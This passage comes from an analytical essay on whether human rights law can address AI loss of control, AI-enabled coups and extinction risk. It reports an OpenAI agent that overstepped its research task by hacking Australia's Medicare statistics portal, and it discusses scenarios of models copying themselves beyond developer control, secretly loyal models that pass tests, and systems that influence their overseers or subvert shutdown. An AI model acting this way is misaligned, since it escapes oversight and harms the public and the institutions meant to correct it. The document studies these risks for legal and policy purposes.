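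The evidence on autonomous replication comes mostly from controlled tests. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best models passed more than half of its tests of the skills needed to replicate, up from about 5% two years earlier. It thought a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed. Those results are now a year old, and agents have since gained access to other organisations' machines outside a test.

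### An escape, stage by stage

Safety engineers often divide an accident into a hazard, an event and a consequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this division to AI and treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, since the same capability can do good or harm depending on what happens next. The division is useful for human rights law because no rights are involved at the hazard stage, and different rights are involved at the event and consequence stages.

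Suppose a company has trained a model that could copy itself to other computers, and keeps it in a secure laboratory. The model is a hazard, but nobody's rights have been violated. Under the Human Rights Committee's reading of the right to life, the government may already have a duty to find out about the model and take reasonable precautions. It would owe that duty to the population in general, and no individual could yet say that the model had done anything to them.

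The model then escapes and breaks into a clinic's network. If it reads patients' files, it interferes with their privacy, which article 17 of the ICCPR protects. If it damages the clinic's computers or runs up bills on its account, the most obvious right at stake is property, which the ICCPR doesn't cover. The Universal Declaration does, and so does a protocol to the European Convention, under which companies can also bring claims. A French clinic might therefore have a claim against France for failing to protect it, while a clinic in Texas would have no equivalent under the ICCPR.

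The model could also escape without breaking into anyone's computers. It might earn money online, rent a server under an ordinary contract to run a copy of itself, and pay on time. Its developer would have lost control of it just as completely, and the copy might be harder to find because nobody would have a reason to report a crime. But the model would not have violated anyone's privacy or property, so human rights law would not cover the escape until the model did something else.

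Human rights law is much more useful once people are hurt. The rights to life and health apply even if no human chose the victims, since the European Court held Russia responsible in the Tyrnauz case for failing to protect people from a mudslide. Lawyers would examine what the government knew and what it could have done at the two earlier stages. The escape would then matter legally, but only as part of the explanation for somebody's death.

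Finally, suppose that copies of the model are running in several countries and nobody can shut them all down. The relevant right is then the right to an effective remedy. According to the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 31, stopping a continuing violation is an essential part of a remedy. A government that can't stop the system can't provide that part, even if it is willing to pay compensation. This is the closest existing human rights law comes to describing a loss of control.

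Even if someone stops the system, its victims may struggle to hold anyone responsible, which Shany calls a problem of accountability. One company may design a model, a second adapt it and a third deploy it, and none may have intended or foreseen what it did. Lawyers call this the problem of "many hands". Governments can reduce it by making a company liable without proof of fault, or by requiring the company to prove that it was careful. These rules make it easier for victims to get compensation, but they don't help anyone shut the system down.

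The right to a remedy also applies only after some other right has been violated, which no liability rule can fix. It therefore can't cover the rented server, and by the time it does apply, humans may have lost control months earlier. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when it happened. A court would need that date to decide whether a government acted in time.

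### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then hacked into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

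OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August at the latest, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The warning went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the warning.

OpenAI told the agency by email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords. Information Age reports that the agent retrieved some non-public data, and OpenAI listed internal program files and settings among the things it had read. If OpenAI's account is complete, the agent violated nobody's privacy, and no patient could claim to be a victim. Human rights law could easily have named the violation if the agent had taken patient records.

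If the agent had read patients' files, a patient could argue before the Human Rights Committee that the government had failed to protect her data. Australia accepts individual complaints to the Committee, though she would have to try the Australian courts first. She could cite *I v. Finland* (2008), in which a nurse with HIV suspected colleagues of looking at her hospital records, but the system kept too little information to show who had opened them. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated the nurse's right to private life by not guarding the records properly, and it didn't require her to prove that anyone had looked at them.

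That would be a strong claim, but it would be about the security of an Australian website. The patient would win because the government had left a weakness in its portal, and she would win on the same grounds if a human hacker had found it. OpenAI's failure to keep its agent on task, or to notice for almost two months that it had strayed, would be background to the case. Responsibility would fall on the Australian government, which was itself the target of the break-in.

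Criminal law doesn't fit much better. The main federal offence of unauthorised access applies only to a person who intended to access restricted data and knew they had no permission. The agent isn't a person, and OpenAI has called the incident unintentional. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, describes such incidents as a new category of cyber risk.

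In November the Australian government published the recommendations of a rapid review, but not its findings. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. These would include "misaligned behaviour", in which a system pursues something its developers didn't intend. The review also recommended preparing options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

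Australia already has an offence of this kind for bribery. Since 2024 a company has been criminally liable if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any manager wanted the bribe paid. An AI version could punish a developer for failing to stop an agent from breaking into a computer, even if no one had told the agent to and no one's data had leaked. The court would have to look at what the developer let the agent do. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access and authority it needs for its task, and an agent researching medical spending doesn't need to run commands on a government server.

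Such an offence would explicitly cover the failure of control, as would some proposals elsewhere. For example, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Australia also plans a safety regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it plans "significant penalties". Legislation could follow in 2027.

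Human rights law can build on rules like these. If Australia passed them, its lawyers could tell the Human Rights Committee that the rules were part of how the country protects life and privacy, and critics could ask what had replaced them if it later repealed them. But the safety statute would define the wrong, because the human rights treaties have no name for what OpenAI's agent did. The treaties would be the reason a state needed such a law.

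### Losing influence without a violation

Each scenario so far involves an event that could, in principle, be given a date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without such an event, even if no system escapes and nobody plans a takeover.

Their argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These needs give ordinary people influence beyond any they have through voting. If AI systems can do most of the work more cheaply, institutions will need people less. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies may come to resemble one that is funded by oil and can ignore its citizens. Competition makes this shift hard to resist, since a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.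 Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others, for instance when companies that no longer need workers lobby for laws that suit them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who still have the vote may be unable to reverse the process, even if they dislike where it is going. They say that formal powers can outlast the influence that made them effective, and that voters may depend on AI systems for information and to carry out the policies they choose. This is a theory about incentives, and nobody has measured the effect it predicts. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain for their method, which required outcomes that could be priced. Chin includes gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk separate from sudden loss of control.

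Human rights law has the same difficulty as the cost estimates. Suppose a ministry lets a model draft replies to letters from the public. Five years later the model also drafts the regulations, and officials approve nearly all of them unread. Elections are held on time and the newspapers are free. Most citizens are pleased because the replies arrive sooner and the regulations are clearer.

Article 25 of the ICCPR gives citizens the right to vote and to take part in public affairs, but they could still do both after officials had stopped governing. The right to work, in the covenant on economic and social rights, obliges governments to pursue full employment but doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Self-determination, the right of a people to decide its political future, seems closer to the problem, but it belongs to peoples, and the Human Rights Committee does not accept individual complaints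 about it. A lawyer could challenge a particular regulation that harmed a particular person. But she couldn't identify the day a ministry's officials stopped governing, and she would struggle to show that the change affected her client more than anyone else.

The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu described this kind of blind spot in 2021. Liu argues that the familiar problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, are the easy ones, because human rights law already recognises them. The harder ones come from what AI makes possible, which can change how people live without anyone using the technology against them. Liu borrows a distinction between injury, which is harm that the law recognises, and damage, which is harm that it doesn't. If a harm counts only as damage, nobody asks who was responsible for it.

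A society that runs largely on AI could exclude people from decisions without formally barring them. Liu compares this to the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses is said to have built over roads on Long Island. Buses couldn't pass under them, so people without cars had trouble reaching the beaches, although no official turned them away.

Liu goes further and argues that human rights have a near-monopoly on how people talk about harm and suffering, and that it should end. Liu's reasoning is that several protections, each with its own gaps, would catch more harms than one system that everybody relies on. The advice is sensible, but the monopoly looks weaker in AI policy than Liu suggests. Australia answered the Medicare breach with plans for a regulator and a criminal offence, and the EU and California have written loss of control into safety rules. Human rights categories are also less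 rigid than Liu implies. The Torres Strait Islanders persuaded the Human Rights Committee to treat a failure to build sea walls as a violation of their right to family life and culture. They succeeded because they could show the Committee that they had lost land and graves, but gradual disempowerment might never produce such evidence.

### Whether new rights would help

Someone who accepts Liu's diagnosis could respond by adding the missing categories. Shany proposes an international AI bill of seven human rights, some new and some adapted from existing ones. It would begin as non-binding, in the hope that binding law would follow, as the two covenants of 1966 followed the Universal Declaration. Several of the seven rights would be of some use against systems that nobody controls, though none is a right to be protected from such systems.

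| Proposed right | What it could add to the law on escaped systems |
|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | The systems people can use should be safe, secure and reliable |
| Privacy protection | Limits on the personal data a system collects or works out |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias | Very little |
| Transparency and explanation | Notice to relevant members of the public after an incident |
| Freedom from manipulation | Possibly a claim if a system deceives people to get its way |
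| Human decisions and human contact | A person who can review important decisions |
| Accountability for harm | Testing, risk assessment and oversight, as well as remedies |

Safety was a common theme in the laws and declarations that Shany surveyed before drawing up the list. The clearest wording was in the Biden White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, since abandoned, which said that Americans should be "protected from unsafe or ineffective systems". In Shany's own list, safety is mainly a condition attached to the right of access. That condition protects a system's users, but not the patients in Nairobi, who weren't using the agent that cut off their power.

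The right to transparency would have applied more directly to the Medicare breach. Shany wants developers to warn the people concerned when something goes wrong during a system's "use", or when a weakness is discovered. OpenAI would have struggled to justify its 83-day delay under such a rule. It might have replied that an internal agent on a test or training run wasn't yet in "use". The drafters of a real treaty would be wise to close that gap.

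The right to accountability would go furthest, because it would cover every stage in the life of a system, including testing before release. Shany writes that the preventive measures need not depend on a claim by any particular person, which would avoid the requirement that defeated the campaigners against nuclear weapons. A state could breach the right before anybody had been hurt, by failing to make developers test for dangerous behaviour. The right wouldn't need a definition of loss of control, because the state's duty would be to have the checks in place.

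Shany's proposal on compensation is less helpful. It would base payments on how predictable the harm was and how hard the company had tried to prevent it. A developer whose model did something wholly unexpected could therefore owe less, although unexpected behaviour is what people fear most about these systems. The proposal also accepts that governments may shield companies that follow the best industry standards, but it would balance this with general compensation funds, so victims might receive money even if no company was at fault.

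The right to a human decision is the only one that bears much on gradual disempowerment. It covers recommendations that officials routinely follow, so it would apply to a welfare office where staff approve all of a model's suggestions. Shany also thinks that in some matters, such as criminal trials, people shouldn't be able to consent to a decision by machine alone, because society has an interest in keeping humans involved. This position is unusual for a human rights proposal, and it is useful here because people may give up their influence willingly. But the right protects individuals facing important decisions about themselves, so it would not stop a ministry from handing the drafting of its regulations to AI, or an economy from ceasing to need workers.

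### Rights as limits on the machine

All of these proposals work through governments and companies. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes also building negative rights into the AI system itself. These are rights that others can respect by leaving a person alone, such as the rights not to be killed or tortured. A cleaning robot would have to avoid injuring the people whose house it cleans, but it would have no duty to provide them with benefits such as a pension. Its owner would choose its goal, and the rights would limit how it could pursue that goal.

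Bajgar and Horenovsky chose rights over "human values" because governments already agree on some rights, at least formally. To avoid arguments about what each right means, they define a violation as whatever a designated court or similar body would judge to be one. The AI system would then have to predict that judgment before it acts, and it could learn to do so from past cases, statutes and human feedback. In an early experiment, they asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, about a plan to increase clicks by drawing users into conspiracy theories, and it identified a threat to freedom of thought. Today's models are far better at such questions.

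A system that can recognise a rights violation may still commit one, so Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest setting a penalty high enough to outweigh anything the system could gain. If the maximum reward for its task is *R*, and its designers want it to reject any plan with a probability of at least *p* of violating a right, the penalty should be *R* divided by *p*. For example, with a maximum reward of 100 and a limit of one in 10,000, the penalty is one million. A plan with exactly that risk has an expected penalty of 100, which cancels out the maximum reward.

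The calculation fails if the reward has no maximum, because a large enough reward would then justify any violation. Designers could convert an unlimited reward to a scale with a maximum, but that changes which gambles the system chooses. For example, its owner might prefer a 25 percent chance of 1,000 units to a 50 percent chance of 100. If the scale turns those amounts into scores of 99 and 90, the first gamble is worth about 25 points and the second 45, so the system chooses the second, against its owner's preference. The method also relies on the system's own estimate of the risk, so an overconfident system will go ahead with plans it should have rejected.

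A capable system might also try to get around the rule by finding a plan that is technically permitted but does much the same harm, or by influencing the judges to approve its plans. Bajgar and Horenovsky regard influence over the judges as one of the main unsolved problems. They suggest letting the judges revise old decisions once they have better tools for detecting deception. They also suggest randomly choosing some plans that the system will not carry out, and asking a later panel to assess the system's predictions of what would have happened. Since those plans are never carried out, the system can't use their effects to influence the panel.

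The legal difficulties are more familiar. States would have to negotiate a convention, agree on which rights to include, and create an expert body to interpret them, perhaps modeled on the international agencies for nuclear energy or chemical weapons. National courts would do most of the enforcement. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even repressive governments to find the convention appealing, because no ruler wants machines to attack people without authorization. They concede that states might weaken the convention during negotiations or ignore it afterwards, and their proposal excludes military systems.

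Courts in different countries also interpret the same right differently. Bajgar and Horenovsky would have a system avoid anything that might count as a violation anywhere within the scheme. This works well for the bans on killing and torture but badly where rights conflict, because a country that interpreted privacy very broadly could stop AI systems everywhere from helping journalists investigate its officials.

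If it worked, the proposal would prevent some of the worst things an escaped system could do before anyone was harmed. It is less suited to preventing the escape itself. A model that rents a server and pays for it violates no negative right, so a system could follow these rules perfectly and still copy itself beyond its developer's reach. Developers would need a separate rule requiring the system to accept correction and shutdown. As Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge, the proposal also offers only limited protection against harms that emerge from society as a whole. Gradual disempowerment is one such harm.

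A more practical weakness is that constraints inside a model protect people only while the developer leaves them on. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI and ran without the safeguards that the company puts on its public models. Someone outside the company would therefore have to check its internal systems as well as the ones it sells.

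## AI-enabled concentration of power

An internal model without safeguards would also be useful to someone who wanted to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how that could happen. In their scenarios, the AI stays under the control of a few people, who use it to seize power or to stay in office against everyone else's wishes.

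Seizing a country has always required the help of many people, who can withdraw it. In July 1994, junior army officers led by Yahya Jammeh overthrew Dawda Jawara, the president of The Gambia. Jammeh ruled until he lost an election in December 2016, and then refused to step down. West African governments sent troops to remove him, the head of the Gambian army said his soldiers would not fight them, and Jammeh flew into exile in January 2017.

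### Doing without soldiers and officials

Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could remove this check. If drones do the fighting and AI systems do the administration, a head of state could program them to obey one person, and no soldiers would be left to refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power.

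A senior person at an AI developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them but behave normally in tests. The army might buy that model and run its drones on it for years before the model turned against the government. The model could also pass its loyalty on to later models, because developers use their models to help build the next ones.

Exclusive access to the strongest model would give a few people the equivalent of a huge expert staff for hacking, weapons design, strategy and propaganda, and none of those experts could resign or leak their plans. Such access looks difficult to get at present, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another (Cotra, 2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*). But a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

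Soldiers can refuse to help someone seize power, and AI companies could try to train their models to do the same. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. Claude is supposed to consider whether the person seeking power is using a fair process, acting openly and staying answerable to courts and voters.

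Current models would be a weak obstacle to concentration of power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 American and Chinese models for help gaining power at someone else's expense. The models refused 23.6 percent of requests on average. They refused more often when more people stood to lose, from 13.8 percent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. Even when a whole society stood to lose, they helped with most requests. The requests named no method, so some of the help may have been ordinary political advice.

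A bigger weakness is that whoever controls a model can train the refusals out of it. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as an alignment tool and not a source of legal liability, so outsiders would have little legal basis to sue if the company abandoned it.

### The rights at stake

Existing rights cover much of what a small group might do with this power.

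| Route to power | Rights it could violate | What the law would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing soldiers and officials | Life, liberty and peaceful assembly, if machines put down protests | The loss of people who might have refused |
| Hidden loyalties | Political participation, if the system acts against an elected government; privacy, if it spies | A loyalty that nobody has used yet |
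| Exclusive access | Privacy, expression, fair trial and participation, depending on the use | The unequal access itself |

Privacy would probably suffer first. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) writes that US federal agencies can legally buy bulk data that links an anonymous social media account to a real name. Freedom of expression and assembly would suffer next, because people who expect the police to identify them are less likely to protest. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and the police apparently used facial recognition to find him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

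Article 14 of the ICCPR guarantees a fair trial before an independent court. A court wouldn't be independent if its judge relied on a model that the government had secretly tuned to favour the prosecution.

The right to political participation, in article 25, is the right most relevant to AI-enabled concentration of power. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996) applies it to every form of government. The comment also calls for voters to be free of "manipulative interference of any kind", which is broad enough to cover a government chatbot that misleads each voter in a different way. It treats a free press and the freedom to criticise the government as conditions of political participation.

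Article 25 is harder to apply to a takeover that leaves elections in place. In a scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, voters choose whichever candidate offers the nicest benefits, and are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that somebody is in charge. A lawyer could reply that, according to the Committee, article 25 requires elections in order to make rulers accountable, but would then have to prove that these elections no longer did so.

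### Why a people can't complain

The right to self-determination, in article 1 of the ICCPR, seems to fit a takeover better than any other right, because it covers a loss that a whole population suffers together. The Human Rights Committee has refused to hear individual complaints about it since a dispute over oil in Canada.

The Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community of about 500 people, hunted and trapped across some 10,000 square kilometres of northern Alberta. The province leased the land for oil and gas exploration. In 1984 the band's chief, Bernard Ominayak, complained to the Committee that Canada had denied his people self-determination. Canada answered that the band was not a "people", and that the complaints procedure was open only to individuals claiming individual rights.

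In 1987 the UN Human Rights Committee accepted the second argument, that an individual can't be the victim of a breach of article 1 because the article gives rights to peoples. In its final decision, *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990), usually called *Ominayak*, the Committee added that the complaints procedure covers only articles 6 to 27, and that it would not decide under that procedure whether the band was a people. Ominayak had warned that this reading would make article 1 unenforceable. The Committee never really answered him, and its reading wasn't the only one possible, since the Optional Protocol lets individuals complain about any right in the Covenant. But the reading did let the Committee avoid judging which separatist movements speak for a people.

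The band won on other grounds. The Committee allowed the band's members to complain together as individuals, and found that the threat to their way of life violated their right as a minority to their own culture. It accepted Canada's settlement offer as an appropriate remedy, though the two sides did not reach a final agreement until 2018.

A nation that lost control of its government would similarly have to present one shared loss as millions of personal ones. The majority couldn't use the minority right, so its citizens would probably rely on article 25. In *Landinelli Silva v. Uruguay* (1981), the Committee found that Uruguay's military-backed government had violated that article in 1976 when it banned former candidates of several left-wing parties from politics for 15 years and took away their vote. Those complainants could point to a decree that named their group. A citizen who still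 had a vote, but whose vote no longer affected anything, would have to show how this harmed her in particular, the test that the Dutch missile protesters failed.

The Committee still refuses complaints about article 1, but it now uses the article to interpret other rights, as in *Gillot v. France* (2002), which concerned who could vote on New Caledonia's future. A lawyer could therefore argue that article 25, read together with self-determination, requires that the actual power to govern rest with the people voters elect. No complainant has tested that argument in a case resembling an AI-enabled takeover.

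Africans have a better option under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which also protects self-determination. After the 1994 coup in The Gambia, the ousted president, Dawda Jawara, complained that the country had violated this right. In *Sir Dawda K. Jawara / Gambia (The)*, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights accepted his complaint, and in 2000 it found that the coup had violated the Gambian people's right to choose their government. In *Self-determination in the Case Law of the African Commission*, Salomon looks to the Commission's rulings for a meaning of self-determination that isn't only about territory and secession. A body like the Commission could find that an AI-enabled coup wronged an entire people. But the ruling did not remove Yahya Jammeh, the coup's leader, who stayed in power for more than 16 years after it.

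### A law written against dictators

This risk arguably suits human rights law better than any other in this field. Many of the people who drafted that law had lived through dictatorship. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a French resistance leader who helped write the European Convention, argued in 1949 that democracies become dictatorships gradually, losing one freedom at a time, and that Europe needed an institution that would raise the alarm early enough.

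The elements of a human rights claim are also easier to identify here than for an escaped AI system. The government is the duty-bearer and acts through its own agencies, and an imprisoned journalist is plainly a victim. Dictatorships are common, so nobody has to settle a scientific controversy about whether the danger exists. A Carter Center study of international law on democratic governance concludes that the law already prohibits the over-concentration of power in the executive, at least in general terms. Its examples include unelected bodies with unfettered executive powers.

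One objection is that courts may hear about an arrest in one case and a closed newspaper in another, and miss the takeover plan that connects them. Article 18 of the European Convention partly answers this by forbidding governments to restrict rights for a hidden purpose. In *Demirtaş v. Turkey (No. 2)* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had detained an opposition leader to stifle political pluralism. The court called for his immediate release, but Turkey kept him in prison for years afterwards.

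The more serious objection is that human rights law depends on human cooperation that AI could make unnecessary. A judgment against a government has an effect only if officials carry it out, or if voters and soldiers turn against leaders who ignore it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, limits the term "extreme" to cases in which AI lets a small group acquire power, disempower a majority and entrench itself so firmly that nobody can reverse the result. Human rights law works best at the disempowerment stage, when people are being watched, arrested or cheated of their votes. Once the group has entrenched itself, the law can still describe what happened, but there may be nobody left to enforce it.

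### Power that nobody has used yet

Human rights law mostly ignores the earlier stage, in which the group acquires the power. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. That gives them great potential power, but it violates nobody's rights. A government also doesn't violate anyone's rights just by having the best model in the country.

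This gap is partly deliberate, for sensible reasons. Every government has police and an army that could overthrow the constitution, so a law that prohibited the mere capacity for abuse would put every government in violation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that, in risk analysis, concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one has to explain how the power would do harm and why the usual means of correction would fail.

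Courts have nevertheless acted against unused power in a few areas. Roman Zakharov, a Russian publisher, complained that phone companies had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to everyone's calls. He couldn't prove that anyone had listened to his. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights still accepted him as a victim, because the system was secret, it could affect any phone user and there was no effective way to challenge it. The court ruled that the existence of such a system without proper safeguards was itself a violation.

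Elections are another such area. In 2016 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled against Côte d'Ivoire because the law gave the government's side too much weight on the electoral commission. The organisation that brought the case didn't have to show that the commission had rigged a vote. Both rulings concerned powers that the law already expects someone independent to supervise. No court has yet said that access to a frontier model needs independent supervision, but a lawyer could argue this from these cases, especially if the model ran the surveillance or the election.

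Human rights law is harder to apply to private power than to state power. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing research on the subject, reports that people who worry about deliberate takeovers disagree about whether a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company is the greater danger. The difference matters because a head of state who uses AI against the public puts the state itself in breach, whereas the victims of a chief executive could only accuse the state of failing to restrain the company. If the company had become stronger than the state, they would be holding the weaker party responsible.

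States have also been willing to leave companies alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Türk's remark about "a handful of men" referred to this kind of power.

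If an insurrectional movement becomes the new government, the law of state responsibility treats what the movement did before taking power as acts of the state. If a company's leaders seized a country, the country might therefore be responsible for their coup, provided a tribunal agreed that they counted as such a movement. Victims would then have to seek a remedy from the people who had carried out the coup.

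### A prime minister with the best model

Suppose a prime minister persuades an AI developer to give the government sole use of its strongest model. An election is due the following spring, and the country is party to both the European Convention on Human Rights and the Optional Protocol.

| Month | What the prime minister does | Could a court find a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| January | Signs a secret contract for exclusive use of the model | Probably not |
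| March | Issues a decree that lets the police search everyone's phone and camera records with it, without a judge's approval | Yes, of privacy: the first point |
| June | Has the police use it to find and detain the organisers of a protest | Yes, of privacy, liberty, expression and assembly |
| September | Gives it control of the voter roll and election complaints, in place of the electoral commission | Yes, of political participation |
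| November | Dismisses the constitutional judges who object | Yes, but probably only a court abroad would say so |

In January, there is little basis for a complaint. The prime minister could say that the country needs the model to defend itself against hackers, and that might be true. A journalist who requested the contract and didn't receive it might have a claim, since freedom of expression sometimes includes access to information that the state holds. Winning could make the contract public but wouldn't end the exclusive access.

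Other rules would be more useful at this stage. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several institutions, audit those systems for hidden loyalties and enforce rules against misuse. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If parliament and the courts could use the model too, they would be more likely to notice what the prime minister was doing with it.

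The March decree is the first act that a court could find to be a violation. Under *Zakharov*, a resident could challenge it without proving that the police had searched her records, provided the system was secret and she had no effective domestic remedy. The government might defend the decree as an emergency power, but it would still have to justify the lack of an independent check. By June the case would be much easier, because identifiable people would be in detention.

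General Comment 25 calls for an independent electoral authority, so handing that authority's work to an AI system that a prime minister controls would probably breach article 25 of the ICCPR before anyone voted. Evidence of later violations could quickly become harder to find. If the system removed a few thousand opposition supporters from the electoral roll, a voter could prove that her own name was missing, but she might never find out why, since only the prime minister's office could examine the model.

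International judges are unlikely to decide any of this before the election. Zakharov waited nine years for a judgment on his 2006 complaint. The country's own constitutional court could act much faster, which gives the prime minister a reason to replace its judges in November. Poland's governing party similarly put its own choices on the Constitutional Tribunal after 2015. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that a panel including one of them was not a lawful court. The Tribunal responded by declaring that the fair trial article of the European Convention could not apply to it. Poland began to change course after voters removed the government in 2023, but this prime minister would have learned to control elections.

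The African Commission excused Jawara from trying the Gambian courts before bringing his complaint, because the junta controlled every branch of government and had barred challenges to its decrees. A prime minister who took over the judiciary would therefore unintentionally give opponents a faster route to international human rights bodies.

The prime minister could also try to close that route. A state can leave the European Convention with six months' notice and the Optional Protocol with three, although the ICCPR itself has no exit clause. Leaving doesn't cancel complaints about what the state did earlier. Glukhin won his case almost ten months after Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention, but by then the court had no practical way to make Russia comply.

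## Future generations and human extinction

If a prime minister used AI to stay in power through a coup, the regime might last a century, and by then almost everyone living under it would have been born after the coup. They would have as much to complain about as the protesters the regime detained at the start. If an AI system killed everyone instead, those later generations would never exist, and it is much less clear that anyone would have wronged them.

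Whether human rights law can express the risk of extinction depends on which people one has in mind. Just over 8 billion are alive now. Others, such as a baby due in March 2027, will be born whatever governments decide about AI. But most of the people who might ever live will exist only if humanity survives, and philosophers call them possible people. "Future generations" usually means everyone who isn't alive yet, so the term doesn't distinguish people who will be born anyway from people who may never exist.

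### What the law says about people not yet born

In paragraph 62 of General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee counts climate change and other environmental damage among the most serious threats to the right to life for "present and future generations". The wording suggests that future people will have this right once they are alive, but it doesn't give them a claim now. The Committee adds that states' duties under environmental law should inform their duty to respect and ensure the right to life, and that this duty should also inform their environmental duties.

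Human rights experts Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023) went much further in February 2023. After almost six years of work, they declared in *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* that future generations are entitled to every human right, including self-determination. They reason that no human rights treaty limits rights to the present. The Universal Declaration gives some support to the opposite view, because its first article describes people as "born free and equal", which seems to mean that rights begin at birth.

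The Maastricht Principles count it as a violation if a state develops or uses AI systems that threaten future generations' full enjoyment of their rights, or fails to regulate research that poses a "reasonably foreseeable and substantial risk" to those rights. They also require anyone who wants to go ahead with a dangerous activity to prove that it is acceptable. The burden of proof grows with the scale, scope and irremediability of the threat, which companies already use to measure severity under the UN Guiding Principles.

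The Principles contain almost everything a campaigner against frontier AI could want, but no government adopted them. *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*, from the Basque ombudsman (Ararteko), calls them a "soft law instrument". The drafters describe them as partly a restatement of existing law and partly a "progressive interpretation and development" of it. The rule on the burden of proof must be part of that development, since the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden in the pulp mills case.

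Governments were more cautious when they wrote their own text. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) said that they had "repeatedly reaffirmed our obligations to future generations". The *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) kept the word "obligations", but the *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) changed it to "our pledge". World leaders kept the weaker word in the final *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which they adopted in New York that September. The drafts don't record who asked for the change, but it looks like an effort to avoid acknowledging a legal obligation.

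The final declaration is not binding and refers throughout to the "needs and interests" of future generations. It comes closest to giving them a right where it promises to protect the right to health for the well-being of "present and future generations". Governments also promised to reduce the risks of new and emerging technologies, without mentioning extinction. The General Assembly will review their progress during the session that opens in September 2028.

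Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has said most clearly that unborn people don't have fundamental rights. Luisa Neubauer, a climate activist, and other complainants challenged a 2019 law on greenhouse gas emissions. In March 2021 the court held that the law violated fundamental rights because it didn't specify well enough how Germany would cut emissions after 2030, according to the court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). Under the law, Germany would use up so much of its remaining carbon budget by 2030 that the complainants might then face drastic restrictions on their freedom.

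The court was protecting the future freedom of people who were already alive. Bodle and Sina (2021) explain in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* that the state's duty to protect life from climate change corresponds to a right held only by living people. The judges held that unborn people have no "subjective" rights, meaning rights that the holder can take to court. But they recognised an "objective" duty to protect future generations, which the state owes even though nobody can claim it as a right.

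The ruling binds Germany, and parliament tightened the law within months. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany*, Neubauer has since joined Greenpeace, Germanwatch and some 55,000 citizens in a new lawsuit over a 2024 amendment.

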